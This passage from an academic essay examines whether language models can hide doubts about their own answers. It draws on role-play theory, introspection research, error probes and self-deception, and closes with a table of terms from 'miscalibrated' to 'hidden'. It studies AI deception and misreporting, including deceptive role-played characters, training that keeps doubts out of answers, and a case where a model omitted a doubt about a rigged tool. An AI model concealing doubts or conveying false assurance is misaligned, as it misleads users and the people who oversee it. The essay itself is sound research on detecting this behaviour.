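The accounts so far assume that the doubt and the report belong to the same subject. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) deny that a language model is such a subject. In training, the network learns to continue texts by and about many different people. When a prompt introduces a helpful assistant, the network produces what such a character would say. On their view, there is no true voice behind the characters, so a chatbot can't literally deceive anyone or be sincerely mistaken, though it can play a character who deceives or is sincerely mistaken.

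They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so it can't have settled on one at the start. A chatbot that says "I did have some doubts about that" may likewise be producing a suitable line on the spot.

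On this view, a probe may detect the model's knowledge rather than the character's doubt. A novelist who knows that the Earth is round can write a preacher who is certain that it is flat. Her knowledge helps her write him, but he isn't hiding anything. Von Klinski and colleagues had models play conspiracy theorists, who may have been as sincere as the preacher. If so, a detector that flagged their statements would have found the model's knowledge that the statements were false, not a lie.

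The comparison with twenty questions has a limit. In that game, the secret object does not exist until the model names it. But an error probe at the end of an answer gives the same reading each time someone regenerates the reply that follows, because a network that processes the same text again computes the same activations, apart from tiny numerical differences. If the probe reads an assessment, that assessment exists before the model reports it. Regenerating the reply can therefore show that the model improvises its report, but not that it had no assessment to report.

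Shanahan and colleagues also explain how to distinguish three kinds of false statement without looking inside a model. If a model is making something up, its answers will vary widely when regenerated. If it is playing an honest character with wrong information, its answers will stay the same. For example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep naming France as champions. If it is playing a deceptive character, its answers may also be consistent within one conversation, but they will change with what the listener knows. A model playing a dishonest car dealer would lie about the car's age to one buyer, but lie about the mileage to a buyer who already knows the age. By playing both buyers, a tester can show that the false statements serve a purpose, and this works equally well for someone who thinks that the dealer is only a role.

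They developed their account for models trained only to predict text, and they say it is unclear whether it holds after further training. Most experiments on stated confidence use assistants that have had such training. When one character appears in nearly every conversation, with much the same knowledge and habits, there is less reason to distinguish it from the network. A dispositionalist might say that having such consistent knowledge and habits is all it takes to be a speaker.

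*Assertion and Belief* (2026) examines when language models' answers treat an assertion as acceptable. It draws on the philosopher G. E. Moore's puzzle about sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe it", which can be true but sound absurd to assert. In one case, a character called Robin has engineering evidence that a skywalk is safe but does not believe it. Models' answers allow her to assert that the skywalk is *not* safe, based only on her belief and against her evidence. This fits a rule that speakers may assert only what they believe better than a rule that they may assert whatever is true or whatever their evidence supports. Models seem to have learned the first rule, under which a person who asserts something while hiding a doubt about it is at fault. But models, like people, could learn this rule without following it in their own answers.

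### What people know about their own minds

The engineer who tells the manager that a part is ready knows he has doubts about it. If people often lacked this kind of self-knowledge, it would be unfair to demand it of a model. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested that it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

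In the experiments with planted cues, Turpin and colleagues' models also favoured an option for its position and defended it on other grounds. People even explain choices they never made. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other one. Many didn't notice and explained why they had preferred it, with reasons that differed very little from those people gave for their real choices. The model in Lindsey's experiments made a similar mistake when it accepted a planted word as its own and invented a reason for it.

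The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further, arguing that people learn even what they believe by interpreting themselves, with the same ability they use to understand others. They draw on their behaviour, circumstances, feelings and inner speech, and do this so quickly that their self-knowledge seems direct.

The usual reply is that people normally know *that* they doubt something, even when they are wrong about why. The shoppers knew which pair they preferred but were mistaken about the cause. *Telling More Than We Can Know* itself cites the psychologist George Mandler's view that "only the products of cognitive and mental processes are available". A recent article on the stocking experiment, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. To hide a doubt, a person only has to know that they have it. For example, an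 engineer can say that something about a part bothers him even if he can't say what it is.

Experiments with planted cues are less relevant to doubt than they first seem, because they test whether a model knows what caused its answer, and people often don't know that about their own answers either. Confidence ratings are a better comparison, and on these the models researchers have tested resemble people much less. A person who says she is certain of an answer rarely calls it a guess a moment later, but the small models in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments gave ratings that hardly agreed from one form of the question to another.

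Even if Carruthers' theory is right, people and models still differ. A person who infers her own doubt has evidence that nobody else has, such as a feeling of unease or a half-formed objection, while a model that judges its answer by rereading it has only the evidence available to every reader. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann expected that a model asked about its beliefs would probably not consult its internal state, and would instead give a reasonable answer in line with its training. Later experiments on introspection suggest that this is too simple for some models, since states planted by experimenters sometimes affect their reports. Private self-knowledge is therefore a matter of degree in both people and models, and depends on how much of the evidence behind a report is unavailable to its readers.

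### Concealment without self-knowledge

Some concealment needs no self-knowledge. A moth with wings the colour of bark is hidden from birds, and its colouring has that function because birds ate more of the moths that stood out. Training could have a similar effect on a language model. If graders prefer confident answers, training will favour weights that keep doubts out of the text, and the model will omit them because of the effect on readers. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can give internal states a function much as natural selection does, even though training adjusts weights in the direction that lowers error, while mutations are random. A model trained this way would meet the condition of purpose but not the condition of access.

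It would still differ from the engineer, because the manager can complain that the engineer could have told him, and nobody can say that of the moth. A private conversation with no penalty for candour may bring out the engineer's doubt. But if a model's omission is like the moth's colouring, changing the incentives in the prompt will not help, and developers would have to change the training or read the doubt from the model's activations.

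Self-deception falls between lying and making an honest mistake. A man who suspects that his business is failing might stop opening letters from the bank and tell his wife that all is well. He may never consciously think that the business is failing, but he opens all his other letters, so something in him registers which ones to avoid. People tend to blame him less than a liar and more than someone who has made an honest mistake. *Self-Knowledge*, a review of psychological research, distinguishes motivated failures of this kind, such as repression, from failures that reflect how the mind works.

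To find self-deception in a model, a researcher would have to show that an internal error signal causes the text to avoid the subject. The comparison with self-deception would be fair if strengthening that signal made the model skip the doubtful step or describe it more vaguely, and did so only when admitting the error would have bad consequences. Datta and colleagues found components late in the network that suppress the right answer, but their experiment doesn't connect that suppression with its effect on a reader.

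### When others can read the state

People ordinarily treat a speaker as the best authority on her own doubts, but a researcher with a probe may have a better reading of a language model's doubts than the model can give. The model may have an internal state that tracks its errors but that it can't detect, much as a chess player's pulse might rise after a blunder she hasn't noticed. In that case, its denial of doubt may be wrong without being dishonest. The denial also isn't evidence against the probe's reading unless researchers have shown that the model can detect the state in question.

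Whoever has the probe's reading is then the one who can disclose the doubt. A company that ran an error probe on every answer but showed users only the answers would know of doubts that its users did not, and it might have a commercial reason to say nothing. It would be fair to accuse the company of withholding doubts, whether or not it was fair to accuse the model.

### Words for findings

Much of the dispute over "hiding" arises because people use the word for several different findings. Each term below means that a specific set of the four conditions is met.

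| Term | Conditions claimed | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | None | The model's stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right |
| Unexpressed | Assessment | The model represents an answer as doubtful, and its report leaves this out |
| Unacknowledged | Assessment, conflict | The report also conveys more assurance than the assessment supports |
| Withheld | Assessment, conflict, access | The model could also have reported the doubt |
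| Hidden | Assessment, conflict, access, purpose | The model also left the doubt out because of what the omission achieves |

Villuri and colleagues use "miscalibrated" more narrowly, for output scores that rank claims well but have a threshold in the wrong place. If the scores reflect an assessment, a verdict lost this way is "unexpressed" in the table's terms, because a model that may only answer YES or NO can't qualify its answer. By contrast, the accountant whose form had no room for her doubt about a ledger entry withheld that doubt, because she could have added a note. A doubt that training has kept out of a model's reports, but that the model can't detect, is "unacknowledged". A researcher who has evidence about the training should describe training's role separately.

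The terms apply only to doubts about the model's own claims, so they don't cover the rigged tool case, where Opus 4.6 left out a doubt about the tool. They also leave open what a belief is. A representationalist can regard the assessment as a belief, and Schwitzgebel can regard it as part of an in-between case, and both can still agree on which tests a researcher must pass before moving from one row to the next.
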